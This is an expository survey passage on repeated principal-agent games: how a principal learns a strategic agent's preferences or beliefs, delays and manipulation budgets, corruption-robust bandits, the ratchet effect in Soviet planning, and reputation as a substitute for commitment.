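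The principal still has to learn the agent's preferences from his reports. An agent who values three jobs at 1, 2 and 3 makes the same reports as one who values them at 10, 20 and 30, so she can't learn the scale of his payoffs, but she needs only their relative sizes. Wu and colleagues represent these as a direction in space, described by a set of angles. She narrows down each angle much as in bisection, by offering rules under which his report reveals which part of the remaining range contains it. Each type of agent has its own angles, and she can't see which type she is facing, so she uses a further procedure to work out which angles belong to the same type.

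The principal then has to choose rules while she is still uncertain. She is optimistic about her own earnings, which leads her to try options that might turn out well. Because she is pessimistic about the agent's incentives, she uses only rules that would make honesty his best policy even if her estimates of his preferences were somewhat wrong.

Her regret, measured against the best rules for a myopic agent whose payoffs she knows, is of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. The number of rounds needed to learn his preferences grows only as a power of $\log T$, so most of the regret comes from the noise in her own earnings. Wu and colleagues contrast this with earlier results on contracts with hidden actions, where regret could grow almost linearly, and attribute the improvement to the reports. The guarantee requires finitely many types, each with some chance of occurring, and no two with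 the same relative preferences.

### Learning what the agent believes

What the principal doesn't know can also be a belief. In *Learning to Design Information*, Li and Lin (2025) study a principal who gives advice. Their example is a platform that sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text processed. The platform has some idea whether a request will succeed and can advise the user to proceed or stop. It earns money whenever the user proceeds.

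Suppose the user gains 1 by proceeding with a request that succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and he believes that 30% of requests succeed. The platform always recommends proceeding if the request will succeed, and does so with probability $q$ if it will fail. Following the recommendation is worthwhile for him as long as

$$0.3 \ge 0.7q,$$

or $q \le 3/7$, about 0.43. The platform wants $q$ to be as high as possible, so $q$ works like a price and 3/7 like the user's valuation. By ignoring some recommendations that he ought to follow, he can pass himself off as more pessimistic and get more accurate advice. The platform can't find out his belief by counting how many requests succeed, since he may be wrong about that.

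Li and Lin use bisection with a delay. The principal keeps $q$ fixed until she has sent the recommendation once, records what the agent does, and then keeps $q$ fixed for another $m$ rounds while ignoring his actions. He can gain at most $\gamma^{m+1}/(1-\gamma)$ by manipulation. If she also learned during the wait, his actions near the end of it would affect the next value of $q$ almost at once.

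Even a small error in estimating the user's belief can make him ignore the advice, because the best advice lies right at the limit of what he will follow. If the platform estimates this limit at 0.43 and sets $q$ there, but the true limit is 0.4286, he ignores every recommendation. Li and Lin therefore adjust the advice so that following it is clearly worthwhile for him, which slightly lowers the principal's payoff.

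The principal's regret is of order $\log^2 T/(1-\gamma)$. One factor of $\log T$ comes from the number of questions and the other from the length of the wait after each. For a million rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, this means roughly 20 questions with waits of about 160 rounds, or about 3,200 rounds in all, ignoring constants. The bound counts all of these rounds as a complete loss because the principal repeats her test during the wait. In the full version of Clinch, the defender plays her best estimate during that time.

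Li and Lin obtain the same rate against a more demanding benchmark. A principal who knows the agent's belief can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value by threatening to stop advising him if he ever disobeys. In one of their examples, she earns 0.7 per round without threats, but with them she can average 0.775 over two rounds if the agent doesn't discount. In the first round she always recommends the action she likes best, so he learns nothing from her advice. He obeys because he would otherwise lose the much better advice she has promised for the second round.

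Threats of this kind work better on a patient agent, but a patient agent is also harder to learn about. As Haghtalab and colleagues point out, a threat works only if the agent looks ahead and believes it, and the principal may need to know the agent's payoffs to design one. Delay does not require the agent to look ahead or believe a threat, or the principal to know his payoffs. A myopic agent best-responds anyway, so the same guarantees hold for him.

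### What slowness costs

The most direct drawback of delay is that the principal gets less information. With a delay of 917 rounds and one usable answer per wait, a million rounds give the principal only about 1,090 answers. That is plenty for a search that needs 20 questions, but far too few to estimate an average to within 1%. Policies that rotate through several offers, as in the pricing problem, use more of the answers but still react to each one late. If the agent's circumstances change, the principal may also be acting on answers that are no longer true.

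Some of this loss is unavoidable. Li and Lin prove that for any learning policy, the principal's regret is at least of order $T_\gamma$ for some belief. They treat the agent's belief as a buyer's valuation and reduce the whole relationship to a single round, as Amin and colleagues did for pricing. In that round, the principal loses at least 1/16 for some belief, however she designs her advice. If the agent doesn't discount, the principal's regret over $T$ rounds is therefore at least about $T/16$.

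Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether another way of hiding the agent's influence would work better than a fixed delay. They suggest random delays, or differential privacy, which adds enough noise to the principal's decisions that no single action by the agent can change them much.

For a very patient agent, the required delay is impractically long. To ensure that the daily buyer with a 10% annual interest rate gives up no more than 0.01 to mislead the seller, she would have to wait about 135 years before acting on his answer.

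## Limits on how much an agent can manipulate

Delay protects the principal only from an agent who discounts the future. An agent who values all rounds equally may still be limited in how far he can mislead her, because he loses some payoff in each round where he departs from his best response. Güçlü and colleagues cap the total payoff he can give up in this way and work out how her regret depends on that cap. They use the game of joint effort towards a target, in which earlier work had already shown what a patient agent can do.

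### The quadratic game

Write $\zeta$ for the size of the target, which only the agent knows. If the principal makes an effort $x$ and he makes an effort $y$, their costs are

$$\text{hers: } (\zeta-x-y)^2+2x^2+\beta y^2, \qquad \text{his: } (\zeta-x-y)^2+y^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight the principal gives to sparing the agent effort. *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025) analyses a single round. The principal announces how she will react to the agent's effort, he acts, and she reacts as announced. Tax codes and insurance discounts work this way.

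If she knew $\zeta$, she could first work out the pair of efforts she would choose if she controlled both, and then announce a rule that makes his half of the pair his best response. A straight-line (affine) rule is enough:

$$x = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,y + k\zeta, \qquad k=\frac{\beta^2+2\beta-2}{\beta(3\beta+2)}.$$

For $\beta = 3/2$, this simplifies to $x = (\zeta - y)/3$, so she does a third of whatever he leaves undone. With a target of 1, he then contributes 0.31 and she adds 0.23. Her cost is 0.46, the lowest she could achieve even if she controlled him. She could get the same result by threatening to do nothing unless he contributed exactly 0.31, but Velicheti and colleagues think a rule that varies smoothly with his effort is easier to defend in practice.

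When she doesn't know $\zeta$, she uses an estimate $z$ in its place. For $\beta = 3/2$, she loses $0.38e^2$ per round if her estimate is off by $e$ and he best-responds. At $\beta = \sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73, $k$ is zero, so the rule doesn't depend on the target and she loses nothing by not knowing it.

### What he wants her to believe

With $m$ again standing for the agent's manipulation, Güçlü and colleagues show that his cost in a round, apart from a constant due to noise, is

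$$D\,m^2 + q\,(z-z^*)^2,$$

where $D$ and $q$ are positive numbers that depend only on $\beta$, and $z^*$ is the estimate he would most like her to have. For $\beta = 3/2$, the cost is $\tfrac{13}{9}m^2+\tfrac1{13}(z-3\zeta)^2$, so he would like her to believe that the target is three times its true size. (In the earlier example, where it was five times, $\beta$ was 1.)

The agent does best when the principal covers the whole target alone. If he does nothing, her rule has her contribute $kz$, where $z$ is her estimate of the target, so the estimate he wants her to hold satisfies $kz^*=\zeta$. Unless the target is zero, when there is no work to avoid, that estimate is correct only if $k=1$, which is impossible because it would require $\beta^2=-1$.

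However, he doesn't want her to be ignorant. If the target is 1 and $\beta$ is 3/2, his loss per round is 0.69 when her estimate is 0, 0.31 when it is correct, and zero when it is 3. Velicheti and colleagues also consider an agent who must choose in advance how accurate her signal will be. He can make the signal noisy but can't use it to lie. For any $\beta$ above about 0.73, he does best to reveal the target exactly.

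### Exploring first and then committing

In *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026), the principal plays a repeated game. She observes the agent's effort with random noise for a while, then fixes her estimate for the rest of the game. If the agent is myopic, her regret is of order $\sqrt T$. Exploring for $n$ rounds leaves a squared error of about $1/n$ in each later round, so she faces the same trade-off, $n+T/n$, as a seller who lowers her price in $n$ steps.

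A forward-looking agent may prefer to force linear regret on the principal. Suppose there are a million rounds, $\beta$ is 3/2, the target is 1, and she averages her observations over the first 1,000 rounds. To make her settle on an estimate of 3, he must exert an extra 0.92 units of effort in each of those rounds, which lowers his payoff by about 1,230 in total. He then does nothing for the remaining 999,000 rounds and saves about 307,000. Her regret is about 1.5 million.

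### A budget for manipulation

Güçlü and colleagues limit the agent's manipulation over the whole game to a budget $C_T$:

$$D\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^2\right]\le C_T.$$

When the agent manipulates in round $t$, he loses $Dm_t^2$ in that round, so $C_T$ limits the total he can give up, on average, to mislead the principal. If $C_T = 0$, he is myopic.

They prove that with the best learning policy, and for the type that is worst for her, the principal's regret is of order

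$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,\,T\}\}.$$

For a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14. Ignoring constants, a budget of 10 therefore doesn't affect the principal's regret, a budget of 1,000 raises it to about 1,000, and increasing the budget beyond a million raises it no further. Her regret is sublinear in $T$ only if the budget is also sublinear in $T$.

### Why no policy does better

If the principal can tell similar types apart, each has a reason to imitate the other. Suppose she can distinguish a target of 1 from a target of 1.01. With $\beta = 3/2$, an agent with a target of 1 can pass for the other type by adding 0.0046 to his effort in every round. Over a million rounds, he loses about 31 from the extra effort and gains about 3,070 from the deception. The loss from a lie grows with the square of its size, while the gain from a small lie grows in proportion to its size, so a small enough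 lie always leaves him better off.

The proof takes two types whose distance apart is proportional to $\sqrt{C_T/T}$, close enough for the agent to afford the imitation.

1. Assume that the principal's regret is far below $C_T$ for both types. Her estimates must then be accurate for both, and neither type can be manipulating much.
2. Let one type copy the other's behaviour by adding a constant to his effort. She sees exactly what she would have seen from the other type, so her estimates move towards the value he prefers.
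3. He gains more from this than it costs him, so he can't have been pursuing his own interest in step 1. Her regret must therefore be of order $C_T$ for at least one of the types.

If the agent's budget grows in proportion to $T$, the result still holds when he falls short of his best strategy by a small fixed amount per round.

The $\log T$ term comes from the noise. Even with honest answers, the principal's squared error after $t$ observations is about $1/t$, and these errors add up to about $\log T$. Güçlü and colleagues show that she can't improve this rate by learning from an agent's manipulation, even though he chooses it according to his type. If her estimate is right and he is honest, she sees what she expected and learns almost nothing new. She learns more only when her estimate is wrong or he manipulates, and both add to her regret.

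### Averaging over the whole game

A simple policy achieves this rate. The principal corrects each observation for the estimate she was using at the time and averages all the corrected values so far. For $\beta=3/2$, an honest agent's effort is $(6\zeta-2z)/13$, so if the principal observes $Y_s$ in a round where her estimate was $z_s$, she infers a target of $(13Y_s+2z_s)/6$. If the average falls outside the range of possible types, she moves it to the nearest end of the range.

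Unlike the policy that explores and then commits, this one never stops learning, so the effect of an early lie fades. Güçlü and colleagues use Hardy's inequality, which implies that the sum of the squares of a sequence's running averages is at most four times the sum of the squares of the sequence. The total squared error caused by the agent's manipulation is therefore at most a constant times his budget, no matter when he manipulates. If he poses as an agent with a target of 3 for 1,000 rounds and then answers honestly, he causes her a loss of about 3,700 over a million rounds instead of 1.5 million.

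The principal can use the policy without knowing the budget. The bound of order $\log T + C_T$ holds for any agent who stays within the budget, including one who wants to harm her.

With a large enough budget, the agent never has to stop lying. If he poses throughout as an agent with a target of 1.4, he uses 0.049 of his budget per round and is still 0.062 better off. The principal loses 0.086 per round, or 86,000 over a million rounds.

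### When manipulation helps the principal

A larger budget is not always worse for the principal, as a counterexample from Güçlü and colleagues shows. The target is either 1 or −1, $\beta$ is 3/2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The principal's crude policy uses only her latest observation and omits the scaling needed for accuracy. With an honest agent and a target of 1, her estimate averages only 0.46.

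The agent would like her to believe 3, so he pushes her estimate up, which at first moves it towards the truth. If his budget is $c$ per round, her long-run regret per round is

$$V(c) = 0.1461 - 0.0460\sqrt{c} + 1.305\,c$$

for $c$ up to 0.01. The square-root term is the benefit to her and dominates when $c$ is small.

| Budget per round | Her average estimate (target 1) | Her regret per round |
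|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.1461 |
| 0.0003 | 0.476 | 0.1457 |
| 0.01 | 0.545 | 0.1546 |

Her regret is lowest at a budget of about 0.00031, and a budget above about 0.00124 leaves her worse off than no manipulation. Her estimate is closest to the truth in the last row, but he makes more effort than she would like, and she loses more from this than she gains from the better estimate. When $\beta$ is 2 and she minds his effort more, even a little manipulation hurts her.

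The benefit to the principal is at most 0.3% of her regret and depends on her using a poor estimator. If the agent used the largest budget in the table to add the same effort in every round against the averaging policy, she would lose only about 0.018 per round. So a principal has no reason to welcome manipulation, but she can't assume that a less manipulative agent will always be better for her.

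### Corrupted data in bandit problems

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a similar budget for bandit problems. One of their examples is click fraud. A website learns which advertisements attract clicks, and a competitor's bots repeatedly call up one of them without clicking so that it looks unpopular. If $r_t(a)$ is the reward from option $a$ in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t(a)$ is the reward after tampering, the total corruption is

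$$C=\sum_{t}\max_a\left|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)\right|.$$

If an algorithm rotates through the options and permanently drops the bad ones, as in the pricing problem, an adversary can get the best option dropped by corrupting only on the order of $\log T$ early rounds. Regret is then linear in $T$. A principal who explores and then commits has the same weakness.

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm at different speeds. A copy that runs in a random 1% of rounds is exposed to only about 1% of the corruption, and when a slow copy drops an option, the faster ones must drop it too. Regret then grows linearly with $C$, and the algorithm doesn't need $C$ as an input. They also prove that this linear growth is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret on clean data is only logarithmic.

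The algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) never permanently drops an option. It works in phases of increasing length, tries options less often if they did badly in the previous phase, and ignores data from before that phase. Its regret bound adds the effect of corruption to the regret from ordinary learning, whereas the earlier bound multiplies the two. With ten options, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, and a total corruption of 100, the bound falls from about 90,000 to about 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

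*Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) obtains a similar result for pricing items described by several features. It limits the number of buyers who behave irrationally instead of the size of the distortion, and regret grows gradually with that number.

The bandit budget sums absolute changes, while Güçlü and colleagues sum squared changes. A distortion of 0.01 in each of a million rounds therefore counts as 10,000 in a bandit problem but only about 100 in the quadratic game (before multiplying by $D$). However, small errors also add less to the principal's losses in the quadratic game, because those losses grow with the square of the error. Her regret therefore grows in proportion to the budget in both settings.

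The agent's motives can also limit the damage. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies a recommendation site where the options are restaurants, and each can offer discounts to improve its own ratings. Three standard algorithms have regret of order $\max\{B, K\log T\}$ for $K$ restaurants with a total budget of $B$. An outside attacker could cause linear regret in two of these algorithms with a budget of only $\log T$, by making the best restaurant look bad. The restaurants can't do this, because each controls only its own ratings and the best one has no reason to lower them. Against one of the algorithms, a restaurant's best strategy is to spend its whole budget on the first customer the site sends.

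### Where a budget could come from

The principal can't enforce a manipulation budget or check whether the agent has kept to it. She would have to compare his action with his best response, which depends on the type she is trying to learn. The limit has to come from the agent, and self-interest alone doesn't provide one. The agent who pretended to have a target of 1.4 was better off in every round, so he had no reason to stop.

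Money is one possible limit. Feng and colleagues point out that restaurants can't give unlimited discounts. But if a restaurant sets aside the same amount for discounts every year, its total budget grows in proportion to time, and so does the bound on regret. Click fraud raises the same problem if a fixed share of clicks is always fake. These results are still useful when the share is small, because the average loss is small too, but they don't show that it vanishes. That requires the agent to have a budget that runs out, such as a fund for launching a new product.

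The agent's impatience can also limit his budget for manipulation, though the principal is then relying on his discounting again. If she delays her reactions long enough that he would give up at most $1/T$ in any round to mislead her, he gives up at most 1 in total over the $T$ rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, a million rounds, and payoffs that vary by at most 1, a delay of 153 rounds is enough.

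It isn't clear how far the exact rate extends beyond the quadratic game. Güçlü and colleagues expect their ideas to carry over to other games, but in the quadratic game a small error in the estimate causes only a very small loss. By contrast, a seller who sets her price a cent above the buyer's valuation loses the whole sale, so the same amount of manipulation could harm her much more.

They also fix the form of the incentive rule and let the principal choose only how she estimates the target. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026) treats a related problem in which she chooses the rule's coefficients, but it assumes a myopic agent and leaves forward-looking ones to future work. Choosing the rule could greatly reduce her regret. With $\beta=3/2$ and a target of 1, suppose she stops learning and adds 45% of whatever effort the agent makes. He can't gain by misleading her, because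 she no longer uses an estimate. Ignoring noise, her regret is about 0.06 per round, compared with 0.086 under the averaging policy when the agent always acts as if his target were 1.4.

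## When the principal cannot commit: the ratchet effect

A seller who waits 66 rounds before acting on an answer must keep a promise that costs her money, because she could earn more by raising the price as soon as she knows that the buyer would pay more. If nothing binds her, she will use what she learns immediately, so a buyer who looks ahead will reveal little.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) traces the discussion back to Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet factories. According to Susan J. Linz's encyclopedia article *Ratchet Effect*, a factory manager who met his annual output target earned a bonus of 40 to 60% of his monthly salary, and more if he exceeded it. But planners based the next year's target on what he had achieved, without giving him more materials. Managers therefore avoided producing much more than the plan required.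 They saved materials for the next year, or produced extra goods and sold them without telling the planners. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system, quotes a Soviet report on a brick plant that cut its baking time to 9.8 hours in 1954, when the industry average was 12.4. Its target for 1955 was 9.7 hours. The plant ran short of raw materials, missed the plan in the first quarter and joined the list of lagging enterprises.

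Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this way of setting targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He takes the planner's rule as given and works out how a manager should weigh a bonus now against a harder target later. Later authors asked what happens when the planner has no fixed rule and does what looks best to her each year.

### A worked example

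An agent can do a job once a round. It costs him either 2 or 6, and only he knows which. The job is worth 10 to the principal, who thinks there is a 75% chance that his cost is 2. Each round she names a price. She has to pay it if he does the job, but she can't promise anything about later rounds. This is a simple case of the model in *Progressive Learning* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017).

Suppose she names a price $p$ that only a low-cost agent is meant to accept. If he accepts, she knows that his cost is 2 and pays him 2 from then on, so he never makes another profit. If he refuses, she takes him for a high-cost agent and pays him 6, which gives him a profit of 4 in every later round. Let $\delta$ be the weight he gives to all later rounds together, relative to this one. He accepts only if $p - 2 \ge 4\delta$, or

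$$p \ge 2 + 4\delta.$$

If the relationship has no fixed end, $\delta$ equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Weight of the future $\delta$ | Lowest price at which he reveals a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 38 |

At any price above 6, a high-cost agent accepts too. He does the job once at a profit and then turns down the later offers of 2, a strategy known as "take the money and run". The principal then learns nothing from an acceptance, so no price separates the two types once the future matters more than the present round, which happens when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. She then pays 6 in every round, and Acharya and Ortner, drawing on earlier work by Oliver Hart, Jean Tirole and Klaus Schmidt, note that in equilibrium she never learns his cost.

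If his cost is 2, she earns 4 a round when she could have earned 8, so her regret is linear. He doesn't have to be very patient for this to happen, since with $\gamma$ = 0.6 his discounted horizon is only 2.5 rounds. A patient seller who could commit to Drutsa's pricing policy would deter such a buyer from large lies just by repeating each refused price four times.

Commitment would help the principal here as well. If she could bind herself to offer 2 in every round, a low-cost agent would gain nothing by refusing, so he would work, and she would average 6 a round (a 75% chance of earning 8) instead of 4. Without a binding promise, she would raise her offer after one refusal, because she would be sure that his cost was 6 and that sticking to 2 would lose her a profit of 4 in every remaining round. The low-cost agent expects this, so he refuses too.

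### Planners and regulators

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, gave the planner more ways to respond. She pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit it produces, and sets new terms after the first of two periods. Only the firm knows whether it is weak or productive.

One of their examples has quadratic costs. Suppose that producing $y$ units costs a weak firm $y^2/2$ and a productive firm $y^2/4$. At a bonus of $b$ per unit, the weak firm produces $b$ units and the productive one $2b$. A productive firm can look weak by producing only $b$, which lowers its profit by $b^2/4$. The planner then sets the second-period terms for a weak firm. She offers a bonus of 1, the full value of another unit to her after allowing for the cost of raising public money, and sets the fixed sum so that a weak firm just breaks even.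 A productive firm makes a profit of 1/2 on those terms. It therefore reveals itself for certain only if

$$\frac{b^2}{4} \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad b \ge \sqrt{2\gamma}.$$

If the two kinds of firm are equally likely and each dollar paid out costs society an extra 50 cents to raise, the best bonus for a single period is 0.9 per unit. That is enough to make the productive firm reveal itself if $\gamma$ is no more than about 0.4. The planner would have to raise the bonus to 0.95 if $\gamma$ = 0.45, and to 1.34 if $\gamma$ = 0.9, although each unit is worth only 1 to her. If she pays less than the bonus required for a given $\gamma$, the productive firm hides its productivity some or all of the time.

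Freixas and colleagues prove that if hiding its productivity costs a firm more as the bonus rises, the planner's best first-period bonus is at least as high as the best bonus for a single period. She may overpay for output to learn whether the firm is productive. Sometimes she does better by offering first-period terms that a weak firm rejects, even though she would want both kinds of firm to produce if there were only one period. A productive firm can then look weak only by producing nothing, which is less tempting than producing a little.

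With only two types, a planner can still separate them if the firm is impatient enough. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) shows that full separation is impossible when the firm's efficiency can lie anywhere in a range. In the paper's model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. She sees what the project cost but not how efficient the firm is or how hard its managers tried. Suppose that every type revealed itself by choosing a different contract in the first period, and compare two firms whose efficiency differs by a tiny amount $d$.

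1. The more efficient firm could choose its neighbour's contract. The regulator would then expect it to be slightly less efficient than it is, and in the second period it could meet her terms with $d$ less effort. This is worth about $\gamma d$ to it. To keep it honest, its own contract must be better than its neighbour's by at least $\gamma d$ in the first period.
2. The neighbour is almost identical, so it values the two contracts almost identically. It too finds the efficient firm's contract better by nearly $\gamma d$. It takes that contract and quits before the second period, when the terms would be too demanding for it.

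So the types can't all choose different contracts, whatever first-period terms the regulator offers. This holds for any positive $\gamma$, whereas separation in the two-cost example fails only above 0.5. Laffont and Tirole also show that if the range of possible efficiencies is narrow, the regulator's best scheme leaves a large share of the types indistinguishable.

The ratchet effect can arise even if the agent has no private information at the start. In Bhaskar's model, neither side knows how hard the job is, as when a firm has just installed new equipment. If the agent slacks, the principal sees poor results and concludes the job is hard, so she offers easier terms later. To prevent this, she has to offer stronger incentives today. But then the agent would rather overwork today, collect the extra pay, and quit when she concludes the job is easy. Bhaskar finds that the principal can't induce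 any intermediate level of effort in the first period, and that long-term commitments solve the problem.

### What a principal would do if she could commit

Laffont and Tirole also show that their regulator would offer the best single-period contract twice if she could fix both periods' terms in advance. The reasoning resembles that of David Baron and David Besanko in 1984. She could replace any plan with different terms in the two periods by one that uses their weighted average in both. Because each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, steady effort is less of a burden on the firm than uneven effort with the same average, so the regulator can get the same work for less money.

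She would promise to ignore everything she learned in the first period. She and the firm are equally patient here, and a seller who is as patient as her buyer also does best to charge the same price in every period.

The result also requires the firm's type, its efficiency, to stay the same over time. If efficiency changes independently from one period to the next, a regulator who can commit does as well from the second period on as if she had full information. When the firm signs the contract, it knows no more than she does about its future efficiency, so she doesn't have to pay the firm to reveal it.

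### Long relationships

In a two-period model, the agent has no reason in the second period to hide what he knows. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) removes this last period by letting an employer and a worker stay together forever. Each round, the employer offers a menu of contracts, each specifying a quality level and a wage. The worker's cost is either low or high. If he rejects the whole menu, the relationship ends.

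When the two are fairly impatient, the employer can learn his cost in a limited number of rounds. She offers two contracts, and a low-cost worker chooses between them at random until he happens to pick the one that gives him away. When they are more patient, she can't get the two types to choose different contracts and keep both. The limit is a discount factor of

$$\frac{1}{1+q_H},$$

where $q_H$ is the quality, between 0 and 1, that it would be efficient for a high-cost worker to produce. If $q_H$ is 0.6, the limit is 0.625.

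As the employer and the worker become extremely patient, only two outcomes remain. Either the employer always offers terms that a high-cost worker will accept and learns nothing, or she offers terms that only a low-cost worker will accept and loses a high-cost worker at once. She chooses the second if the worker is likely enough to have a low cost. For example, if she can earn at most 8 per round from a low-cost worker and 4 from a high-cost one, she chooses it when the probability of a low cost is above one half.

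The principal can insist on low wages here only because a refusal is final. In the worked example, her position was weak because she could always come back with a better offer. Gerardi and Maestri also consider an employer who may rehire a worker after he has turned her down. If both parties are very patient, they can then reach an outcome almost as good for her as full commitment. But a wide range of other outcomes is also possible, so she is not guaranteed the good one.

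Acharya and Ortner found that a changing economy can restart learning. Return to the agent with a cost of 2 or 6 and a $\gamma$ of 0.6, who would normally reveal a low cost only for a price of 8. Suppose a slump lowers the value of the job to 4 and is likely to last, so that good times make up only 30% of the future as he weighs it. During a slump, the principal wouldn't hire a high-cost agent anyway. Posing as one is therefore profitable only in good times, and the price of the truth falls to

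$$2 + 4 \times 1.5 \times 0.3 = 3.8.$$

A high-cost agent refuses that price, so the principal learns the agent's type. In the full model, under fairly natural assumptions, the principal learns only in bad times. She may learn the agent's cost gradually, and in some cases she eventually earns as much as if she had always known it. The order of early booms and slumps can permanently affect how much she learns, so two identical firms may end up with different profits because one had its slump first.

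### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

A principal who can't bind herself may still become known for keeping to a course of action. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study a patient player who meets a new opponent in every round. Each opponent has seen all earlier rounds and thinks there is some chance, perhaps very small, that the patient player is a committed type who always plays the action she would most like to bind herself to.

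In Conitzer's two-by-two game, that action is Down if the principal can't commit to randomizing. She gets 2 if the agent answers Down with Right and 0 if he answers with Left, and he plays Right if he thinks Down is more likely than Up. Suppose agents initially give the committed type a 1% chance, and an ordinary principal decides to play Down every time. Whenever an agent thinks Down is no more likely than Up and then sees it played, the probability he assigns to her being committed at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. A probability of 1% can double at most six times without exceeding 100%, so at most six agents play Left and the rest play Right. If the initial chance is one in a million, at most 19 play Left.

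If her discount factor is 0.99 and those six rounds all come at the beginning, she averages about 1.88 per round, compared with 1 if the agents thought she couldn't be committed. She gets at least this much in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the agents consider possible. The agents only have to expect her to play Down, even if they don't believe she is committed. Later work by Fudenberg and Levine extends the result to commitments to play each action with a fixed probability, which would bring her average close to 2.5.

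In this way, an employer who hires new workers every season could become known for never cutting piece rates after a good year. But the ratchet effect is a problem mainly with agents who stay, and they also worry about how the principal will treat them in later rounds. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, constructs a game in which the principal would like to play the same action forever and earn 10 a round. The agent gives the reply she wants in only 19 rounds out of 20, so she averages 9.5. He would earn more in the remaining round by cooperating, but he doesn't because he thinks that some type of principal might punish any break in the pattern forever. Since he never breaks the pattern, he never learns that this principal wouldn't punish him.

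Schmidt shows that reputation reliably works against a patient agent only in games of "conflicting interests", where the principal's favourite commitment leaves the agent with no more than he could guarantee himself anyway. He then has nothing to lose by giving his best response. In the worked example, a reputation for never paying more than 2 comes close to this, since even a low-cost agent makes no profit at that price. But a planner's promise to leave targets alone lets a productive firm keep a surplus. The firm could lose that surplus if it trusted her and was wrong, so Schmidt's guarantee doesn't cover such a promise.

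Even in games of conflicting interests, the principal must be much more patient than the agent. The more he cares about the future, the more rounds he may spend testing her. The pricing guarantees depend on a similar difference in patience.

If the principal and agent are equally patient, reputation can fail even when both want the same thing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives a simple case in which each player chooses B or O, and each gets 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Suppose the principal might be committed to B. Cripps and Thomas (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, proved that games of this kind have equilibria in which she earns little more than the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the agent does, here 0, if the chance of commitment is small and both players are very patient. Greater patience makes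 the principal willing to play B without reward for longer, but it may also make the agent take longer to convince.

Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas, in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, found a payoff that reputation does guarantee against a patient agent in any game, though it is usually lower than the payoff guaranteed against short-lived agents. Reputations may also wear away. Wolitzky describes a result for games in which opponents see the long-lived player's actions only through noise. Once they trust her, she can gain by deviating occasionally, because they attribute what they see to chance. Over time, though, they learn that she isn't committed.

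### How credible is a promise not to learn?

A planner who can commit never does worse than one who can't, as Freixas and colleagues point out, because she could always commit to doing what she would have done anyway. They suggest that planners still don't commit because they are free to change their own rules and their successors may not feel bound by them. Plans for many years ahead also take a lot of work to write, especially if they have to specify how the planner will respond to news she can't yet foresee. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a government that can't bind the next one.

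During perestroika, Soviet reformers tried to commit for longer by extending the planning period to five years, so that a good year would not immediately bring a harder target. According to Linz, the ratchet effect persisted. Managers still depended on other factories for their supplies, and their bonuses still depended mainly on the annual target.

We can roughly estimate how much a principal would save by breaking a promise of delay. Suppose she has been paying 6 for the job, discovers that it costs the agent 2, and has promised not to act on this for 66 rounds, as in the earlier example with $\gamma$ = 0.9. Breaking her promise would save her 4 a round, or 264 in all. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the delay is 917 rounds and she would save 3,668. She has to promise a more patient agent a longer delay, which gives her more to gain by breaking the promise and him more reason to doubt that she will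 wait.

It helps if someone else can hold the principal to her promise. Acharya and Ortner review several proposals. An independent third party could write the contracts. Competition for experienced workers could also help, since a worker whose employer cuts his piece rate after a good year can take his skills elsewhere. Workers may also deter her by threatening to punish a change of terms. A Soviet manager had few such options, because the planner who set his targets also controlled his supplies.

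## Agents who are themselves learning

A Soviet factory manager held back because he could foresee what the planner would do with a good result. A no-regret agent instead learns from how well his actions have done so far and ignores the effect of his choices on what the principal offers next.

Online advertisers are the usual example, since many let software adjust their bids. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, point out that search engines rarely publish their rules for setting reserve prices, so an advertiser often lacks the information needed to plan against them.

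But his responses to the past are predictable, so the principal may be able to manipulate him.

### Two kinds of regret

Theorists call the agent's shortfall from the best single action in hindsight his external regret:

$$\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v(x_t,b)-v(x_t,y_t)\big].$$

Swap regret is a stricter test. It asks how much he would have gained by consistently replacing each of his actions with another, for example by playing Middle whenever he played Right:

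$$\max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v(x_t,f(y_t))-v(x_t,y_t)\big],$$

where $f$ gives the replacement for each action. Both formulas hold the principal's actions fixed, although she might have acted differently if he had (policy regret allows for this).

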